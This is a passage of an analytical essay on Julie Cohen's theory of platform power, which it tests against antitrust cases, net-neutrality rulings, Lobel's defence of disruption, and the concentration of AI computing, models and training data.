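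The EU adopted the Digital Markets Act in 2022 partly to avoid such delays. The Commission designates companies as "gatekeepers", mainly by size, with thresholds such as 45 million monthly users in the EU. Gatekeepers must then follow a list of rules, which the Commission can enforce without proving harm. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own services above rivals' or combine personal data from different services without consent. In April 2025, the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting what app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. It fined Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying and accepting personalized advertising. The Act addresses Cohen's objection more directly than any other change since 2017, because the Commission does not have to infer power from prices.

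American judges have shown that prices can still be evidence of market power if a court looks at the customers who pay. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. People search for free, but Mehta found that Google could raise the price it charged advertisers for text ads without worrying about competitors.

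Mehta's remedies, in September 2025, were milder than the government wanted. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and let it keep paying for default placement. But he banned exclusive contracts for its search engine and its Gemini AI app, and ordered it to share some of its search index and data on users' behaviour with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. He showed restraint partly because he thought chatbots had begun to threaten Google's position in a way that no search company had for years. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

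The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did worse against Meta, which it accused of buying Instagram and WhatsApp to protect a monopoly. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had not shown that Meta still had a monopoly. The FTC had defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family. But by the time of the ruling, Americans spent only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook, and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram, looking at friends' posts. When either app was unavailable, many users turned to TikTok or YouTube, so Boasberg counted those as competitors. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

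That evidence counts against Cohen's view that users are stuck, at least for people who want something to watch. It is less relevant to people who want to leave a platform with their friends and photographs, because spending time on TikTok does not transfer those from the old platform.

### Disclosure where information is plentiful

Consumer protection law relies heavily on disclosure. In Cohen's account, this approach assumes that information is scarce and hard to obtain, so making a seller reveal a fact will help buyers choose. On a platform, information is abundant, but the company has far more of it than its users do. The company decides where a notice appears and what surrounds it, and it can test which version people ignore. It can also offer different prices or versions of a product to different people, which makes comparison difficult.

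For example, a New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires a shop that sets a price using a customer's personal data to say so beside the price. The notice does not tell the customer whether she is paying more than other people or which data affected the price, though the shop knows both.

Laws against discrimination often forbid decision-makers to use certain information. Cohen thinks these laws are easy to evade. A lender barred from considering race can use a model that finds the same pattern in postcodes and shopping habits, and a regulator then has to detect this in a system it cannot easily inspect.

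A 2022 settlement between Meta and the US Justice Department suggests that the problem is easier to solve than she feared. The department alleged that Meta's algorithms discriminated in deciding who saw housing advertisements. Meta agreed to build a system that compares who sees a housing advertisement with who is eligible to see it, and narrows differences by sex and estimated race. Regulators can check results like these even if they can't explain the model. But in April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal results without proof of intent.

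Regulators have also begun to treat manipulative website design as an offence in itself. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had tricked people into joining Prime and made it hard to cancel. The EU's Digital Services Act bans manipulative design on platforms. A broader American rule would have required companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up, but an appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025.

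### Net neutrality without the platforms

Net neutrality is the principle that internet access providers, such as Comcast and Verizon, should treat all sites and services equally. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to pursue it under a statute last thoroughly revised in 1996. In 2014, a court threw out the FCC's first rules because of how the agency had classified internet providers. The FCC then reclassified them as common carriers, a category designed for telephone companies, and issued new rules in 2015.

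Cohen objected to this arrangement because telephone law gave little guidance on which kinds of traffic management were legitimate. It was also little help with zero rating, in which a provider does not count the use of certain apps towards a customer's data limit. Zero rating makes access cheaper but favours the chosen apps.

Her larger objection was that the rules did not apply to Facebook or Google. An access provider could not slow one news site to favour another, but Google could rank one far below the other. She thought this distinction was arbitrary if the aim was to stop companies from steering information in their own interest. Google presented itself as needing fair treatment from access providers, although the largest platforms already had the equivalent of fast lanes.

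The FCC repealed its net neutrality rules in December 2017 and restored them in April 2024. In January 2025, a federal appeals court struck them down, holding that broadband was an "information service" under the statute. The Supreme Court had recently told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, so the FCC will find it hard to restore the rules again without an act of Congress. California and some other states still have their own.

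The EU imposes net neutrality rules on access providers and, through the Digital Markets Act, bans self-preferencing by search engines. Different regulators enforce the two laws. The gap in American regulation therefore seems to result more from Congress's failure to legislate than from the division of authority that Cohen emphasized.

### Lobel's case for disruption

In *The Law of the Platform*, Lobel (2016) takes a much more favourable view of companies that escape old rules. Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, starts from the effort of making a deal. Someone with a spare room has to find a guest, agree on terms and decide whether to trust a stranger. Platforms make each step easier, so people make exchanges that previously were not worth the trouble. In a study that Airbnb commissioned, 14 per cent of its customers in San Francisco said they would not have visited the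 city without Airbnb.

Lobel also argues that many of the rules platforms avoid never did the public much good. New York had 21,000 licensed taxis in 1931 and only 12,779 in the mid-2000s, when it had a million more inhabitants. The limit on licences raised the value of existing ones and left passengers with fewer cabs. In 2015, Orlando ordered ride-hailing companies to charge the same rate as taxis, $2.40 a mile, which protected taxi firms from cheaper competition. Where a rule serves a real purpose, such as safety, she would pursue it directly, for instance by requiring insurance. She thinks customer ratings can replace much of what licensing does, because customers rate drivers continually, whereas a licensing authority may check a driver only once.

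Lobel takes her general principle from patent law, which encourages competitors to "design around" a patent by finding another way to do the same thing. She would likewise leave a business that falls outside a regulation free to operate unless it is avoiding a burden that the law had good reason to impose. On this view, legal disruption is "a feature, rather than a bug", because it makes lawmakers ask what a rule is for.

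She still favours some regulation of platforms. She would make them collect taxes, and she regards employment and zoning as hard cases that voters must decide. On employment, she notes that insecure work was spreading before Uber existed, and that FedEx lost similar lawsuits over its drivers. She suggests giving all workers some protections whatever their status, which is close to what Massachusetts and California have since begun to do. She also accepts that platforms that become near-monopolies may need regulation.

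A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, objects that investors' money partly subsidised Uber's low fares. Uber lost $2.8 billion in 2016, and one analyst thought it was covering 60 per cent of the cost of each ride. That objection has lost some force because Uber has made an annual profit since 2023. The reviewer's other worry, which has held up better, is that Lobel's system of ratings leaves a great deal of personal data in private hands, and that companies often regulate themselves well only when they fear government regulation. Ratings can also be uninformative. Georgios Zervas and colleagues found in 2015 that nearly 95 per cent of Airbnb properties averaged 4.5 or 5 stars.

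Cohen and Lobel agree on more than their tone suggests. Both think that platform companies exploit definitions and that the old categories fit badly, and Cohen's article does not defend taxi licences. They disagree about what to do while the facts are unclear. Lobel would let the companies operate while regulators work with them and learn from data. Cohen thinks that leaving companies free by default has already given them a legal advantage, and that voluntary standards reduce the pressure to develop proper public oversight. She also doubts that regulators will learn much, because the companies keep the evidence secret.

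Lobel's approach is convincing for taxi rides and spare-room rentals, where customers and neighbours can see most of what happens. Cohen's is stronger for ranking, targeted advertising and automated dismissal, where outsiders usually learn of the harm only after a court or regulator forces the company to disclose it.

### Has the countermovement come?

Cohen left open whether platforms would provoke a countermovement like the one Polanyi described. A fair test is whether new laws limit what companies may do and whether those limits last.

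Europe comes closest to succeeding. The Digital Markets Act and the Platform Work Directive both restrict how platform companies operate, and the Commission has begun imposing fines under the Digital Markets Act. But 23 of the 27 member states missed the directive's deadline. The EU also faces pressure from the US government. In 2017, Cohen described platform companies as conducting a kind of diplomacy with governments, and Denmark had just appointed an ambassador to deal with them. Since 2025, the US government has backed these companies by threatening tariffs on countries whose digital rules it considers unfair to American companies.

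In the United States, federal policy has mostly moved the other way. Federal net neutrality rules are gone, the Department of Labor has loosened its test for contractors, and Congress has passed no equivalent of the EU's Digital Markets Act. The main exceptions are the Google search case, whose remedies are under appeal, and state laws, which can have mixed effects. California's Proposition 22 guaranteed drivers minimum pay for part of their time, but the companies funded the campaign for it and kept the contractor classification they wanted.

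A countermovement can be under way despite rollbacks. Britain passed an effective factory act in 1833 but did not limit women and teenagers in textile mills to a ten-hour day until 1847, and employers fought both laws. Labour protection for platform workers may follow a similar course. In 2026, the International Labour Organization adopted its first treaty on platform work, though Simet and Bacciarelli note that governments have yet to ratify it.

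On the evidence so far, a countermovement has begun in Europe, while the United States has a collection of state laws and lawsuits that a change of government or an appeal could undo. Most of the new rules regulate how companies rank, combine data and dismiss workers, but still let them base their business on collecting personal data in exchange for access to their services.

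## Whether the argument fits the concentration of AI

Several of the companies that Cohen wrote about in 2017 now build AI systems, but her article says little about AI. She treats machine learning mainly as a technique that platform companies use to find patterns in people's behaviour and turn them into predictions. When discussing discrimination law, she adds that regulators cannot easily inspect it. She also writes that what people say to each other matters far less to the platform business than what they do. That remark is now dated, because companies train chatbots largely on what people have written.

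Cohen's account of private power may still apply to AI companies. She developed it in 2017 by comparing platforms with states, and two later articles extend it to the people who control technology companies and to the data behind AI.

### Platforms as sovereigns

International lawyers commonly define a state by its territory, its permanent population, its government and its capacity to deal with other states. Cohen argues that dominant platforms increasingly resemble states in all four respects. A platform's territory is the space its software marks off, and the company guards the borders. Its population is its regular users, and Facebook had 1.94 billion monthly users in March 2017, more than the population of any country. Its government is the company, which makes rules on matters such as harassment and hate speech and punishes users who break them.

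Platform companies also conduct diplomacy. Denmark acknowledged this by appointing its digital ambassador. Facebook sent staff around the world to meet officials, and Microsoft's president spoke in 2017 of becoming "a trusted and neutral digital Switzerland".

The law professor Anupam Chander had already rejected much of this comparison in *Facebookistan* (2012). He argued that virtual territory does not count as territory, and that the huge user numbers were irrelevant because people can leave Facebook and the average user has only a few hundred friends there. Cohen replies that leaving has become harder, and that users who have never met must all obey the same rules, as citizens do.

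Her reply is fair, but a state can also tax and imprison people, whereas a platform can usually do no worse than exclude them. When X defied a Brazilian judge's orders in 2024, Brazil blocked the site for more than a month, until X complied and paid its fines. Cohen calls platform sovereignty "emergent and performative", so she does not claim that companies have a state's legal authority. Comparing platforms to states works best as a description of how platforms govern their users.

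Chander's objection is stronger when applied to chatbots. A person can switch from ChatGPT to Claude and get an answer to the same question at once, without leaving friends behind as they would by leaving Facebook. Switching is harder when an assistant has stored months of conversations or has access to the person's email and files, but it still doesn't require anyone else to move.

### From companies to the men who control them

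In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025), Cohen turns from platform companies to the small group of very rich men who run them. She takes her definition of an oligarch from the political scientist Jeffrey Winters, who describes oligarchs as people who use massive personal wealth to defend or increase that wealth and their social position. Capitalists also affect politics through their economic use of wealth, but oligarchs use wealth politically, which in turn has economic effects.

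Many of these men keep control through dual-class shares, which give founders more votes per share than other investors. For example, a founder might own 10 of a company's 100 shares. If each of his shares carries ten votes and every other share carries one, he has 100 of the 190 votes, and the other shareholders cannot outvote him. Companies that raise money from the public normally accept more accountability in return, but Cohen argues that founders such as Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have avoided it.

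Cohen applies the argument too widely. She names only Apple and OpenAI as exceptions among the leading companies, but the founders of Microsoft and Amazon no longer hold a majority of votes. Among AI developers, her description fits Meta and Elon Musk's xAI much better than OpenAI, whose board answers to a non-profit foundation.

In 2017, Cohen described companies that avoided rules and resisted governments' demands, but by 2025 she thought tech oligarchs were trying to remake the state. Her main example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Musk led at the start of President Trump's second term. DOGE dismissed staff, ended programmes and gained access to the computer systems that federal agencies use to make payments and handle personal data.

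Cohen thinks tech oligarchs want to decide how the state spends its money and runs its operations, not only to shrink it. They need a rich state because it buys from them. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, for example, depends heavily on government contracts.

Musk's career in government complicates this. He left in May 2025 and quarrelled publicly with Trump within days, which put $22 billion of SpaceX contracts at risk, according to a Reuters report that Cohen cites. By November, a senior official said DOGE no longer existed as a central body. DOGE's changes may outlast his tenure, but a president could still end the access that Musk's wealth had helped him obtain.

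Cohen also counts the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, among the oligarchs' projects. She groups it with space colonization, which many observers have also dismissed as fantasy. She takes it seriously because it puts vast amounts of data and computing power under private control, and because its backers hope to replace existing institutions with systems that they run. She links it to longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions. In her account, this view lets oligarchs treat present inequality as acceptable for the sake of the future.

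Cohen's account is more convincing about control than about motives, because the men she discusses disagree about AI. One of them, the investor Marc Andreessen, published a manifesto in 2023 that listed "existential risk" among the ideas he opposes, whereas many longtermists regard that risk as the main reason for caution. But a government does not need to know what a founder believes to worry about one person directing a very capable AI system without effective supervision.

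### Products and platforms

A simple chatbot does not fit Cohen's definition of a platform, because it does not stand between other parties. The user asks a question and the company's own model answers it. A business that pays for access to a model to use in its own software is also just a customer buying an input. In 2025, OpenAI still earned most of its revenue from subscriptions.

In autumn 2025, OpenAI began letting companies such as Booking.com and Spotify offer apps inside ChatGPT. It also let Americans buy from Etsy sellers without leaving a conversation, with the seller paying a fee. In early 2026, it began showing ads to some American users. A company that runs an assistant with these features serves users, sellers and advertisers on different terms, and can charge one group to subsidize another.

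Cohen's worry about paid placement also applies to AI assistants. OpenAI said advertising would not influence ChatGPT's answers, but users cannot easily check this. When an assistant recommends one hotel, users are less likely to notice the others than they would be on a page of search results.

Cloud companies fit her definition even better. Amazon's cloud service sells access to Anthropic's Claude alongside Amazon's own models, and Google sells Claude alongside Gemini. The cloud company bills the customer and sets the terms of sale while competing with the developers whose models it offers, much as Amazon does with merchants on its shopping site. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, so they profit from a rival's success.

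Some AI products affect exchange in a way that Cohen did not describe. When a chatbot or search engine summarizes a news article, it may remove the reader's reason to visit the publisher. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that Google users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits with an AI summary and 15 per cent of visits without one. Summaries may appear mostly on questions that need no further reading, so they may not account for the whole difference. To the extent that they do, the company is replacing the publisher instead of connecting it with readers.

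### How concentrated AI is

The number of users is the simplest evidence of concentration. OpenAI (September 2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap*. That is a very large audience to offer advertisers and app makers, but not necessarily a captive one. People can use several assistants, just as some drivers work for two ride-hailing apps.

The cloud market offers stronger evidence. The market analyst Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon received 29 per cent of global spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20 per cent and Google 13 per cent. Few companies can afford data centres on that scale. Most AI developers rent at least some of their computing power, and even a developer whose models are better than Google's can depend on Google for the computers that run them.

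The market for models is more contested. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked a Google model first, when it was open only to selected users. By mid-November, it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026). A change of leader within weeks is evidence against a settled monopoly, although the lead keeps passing among the same few companies.

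The ranking also shows that a company with more than a billion users need not have the best model. Many people may stay with ChatGPT out of habit, which would support Cohen's view that platforms are sticky. It is equally possible that most of them ask questions any leading model can answer. Market shares alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Open-weight models also limit the leaders' power. Their developers publish the numerical values that a model learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the developer cannot take it back. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka put the best of them some months behind the leading closed models. That gap hardly matters for drafting letters or sorting invoices, so open models limit what closed developers can charge for such work. It matters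 more in fields where being first brings a lasting advantage, such as finding security flaws. Many users of open models also still have to rent computers, often from the same cloud companies.

The evidence suggests that computing power is more firmly concentrated than the ability to build good models. Access to users falls between the two, and may become more concentrated if assistants become the usual way to reach shops and services. Regulators have taken this possibility into account, since the Google search remedies also cover its Gemini app.

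### Training data as infrastructure

Competition among developers would not reassure Cohen if they all trained on similar data. In *Public Utility for What?* (2026), she argues that regulators have concentrated on AI models and neglected the datasets behind them. She calls the very large datasets used to train generative AI "AI datastructures" and treats them as infrastructure.

Her argument starts from infrastructure in general, which makes some activities easy and others difficult. People get used to it and stop noticing it until it breaks. A dataset can work the same way. Somebody decides what to include, how to label it and what to link together, and at a large enough scale those decisions organize other people's activities. For example, a company with detailed mapping data can redirect traffic across a whole city, whereas a road's owner controls only the traffic on that road.

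Cohen then points out that people increasingly use generative AI to find information, write and make images. The data behind it therefore influences a wide range of activities, as a power grid does. Her last premise is that much of this data comes from the open internet, including social networks that companies designed to hold attention and spread whatever attracts it. A model trained on this material learns both the words and the patterns those designs encouraged.

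She blames these patterns for what she calls "simulation" and "sociopathy". Simulation is what most people call hallucination, in which a model presents invented information as fact. Sociopathy is amoral or antisocial output. She concludes that regulating models without regulating their data will not fix either problem.

Popularity has influenced the data used to train language models. For GPT-2, released in 2019, OpenAI collected web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three "karma", a score based on other users' votes. OpenAI treated the votes as a sign of quality.

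The step from popularity to the two faults is weaker. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models would invent facts even if their training data contained no errors, because some facts appear too rarely for a model to learn and standard tests reward guessing more than admitting ignorance. On this account, better data would reduce invented facts but not eliminate them.

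Other research supports Cohen's belief in acting on the data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons before training a set of small models. The models still lacked knowledge of the subject even after further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text. Filtering can evidently work for a well-defined subject, but it may not work for a manner of speaking or a tendency toward conspiracy theories, which may be spread across millions of pages.

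The word "infrastructure" also fits some datasets better than others. Common Crawl, a non-profit, publishes an enormous archive of web pages, which supplied about 60 per cent of the training mix for GPT-3. Many developers have built on this archive, so it is a shared resource. A company's private dataset reaches the public only through that company's models, so it is more like a trade secret than infrastructure.

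### What public utility law leaves out

American states have long regulated electricity and water companies as public utilities, which must serve customers on fair terms and at approved prices. Some legal scholars want similar rules for AI. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman propose measures to widen access to resources such as computing power. Cohen supports wider access and adopts utility law's principle that government may shape an essential service even when private companies provide it.

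Cohen objects that utility law mostly concerns who gets the service and at what price, and leaves the company to decide how to produce it. An electricity grid is a natural monopoly whether it runs on coal or sunlight, and a city can take its water from a river or from an aquifer it is draining. Those choices matter greatly to the public, so legislators had to add environmental laws such as the Clean Air Act. Established utilities have also resisted redesign. Cohen expects the same difficulty with AI, since giving more developers access to the same data would not improve the data.

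She makes four groups of proposals, each in response to an existing approach to governing AI. She presents them as options for policymakers to explore and leaves most of the details open.

| Existing approach | What Cohen thinks it misses | What she would add |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing model weights | Developers usually keep the datasets secret | Compulsory disclosure of where data comes from and how developers organize it |
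| Adjusting a model after training | The data that caused the problem stays in place | Restrictions on harmful kinds of training data |
| Assessing the risks of models and their uses | Testing outputs is an indirect check on data | Limits on excessive data and energy use, and grants for methods that need less of both |
| Building larger models with more data | More data of the same kind would make the faults worse | Experiments with public datasets, drawing on institutions such as libraries |

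The restrictions on training data are the boldest part. They would cover data about what holds people's attention, data from paid promotion, and data from networks of fake accounts. Cohen compares such data to chemicals that regulators consider dangerous in any amount and remove from the supply chain at the factory.

The comparison is hard to apply to attention. A clear explanation of a tax rule may be prominent on Reddit because hundreds of people voted for it. If a regulator banned everything that popularity had helped to spread, developers would lose much of the useful writing on the internet, but banning only the vote counts would still leave popular posts dominating the data. Cohen does not say where she would set the limit.

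American companies would probably also claim a First Amendment right to choose their training data, as platforms have done for their feeds. Cohen thinks that argument should fail, but sets it aside to keep it from taking over the discussion. She does not expect copyright to keep the material she objects to out of training data, whatever courts decide about AI training, because much of it is under copyright and a developer with a licence could use it.

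Disclosure is more practical, and some governments already require a version of it. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. A California law with a similar aim took effect in January 2026. Outsiders can use these summaries to learn roughly where the data came from, but probably not how popularity influenced its selection. Cohen wants regulators to be able to see that too.

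### Where the analogies stop

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues (2026) object that analogies to platforms and infrastructure misdescribe advanced AI. The objection matters for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision and may make decisions that people using a road or marketplace normally make themselves. An agent that books a business trip, for example, may choose the airline, accept the contract and pay.

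Platform regulation can deal with part of this. A rule against self-preferencing could stop an agent's developer from steering travellers towards its own booking service, and an access rule could let a small airline compete for those travellers. Neither rule would settle who pays when the agent misunderstands an instruction and buys an unwanted ticket, or how a company should test an agent before letting it spend money. Those questions are closer to product safety and the law on people who act for others than to anything in Cohen's account of platforms.
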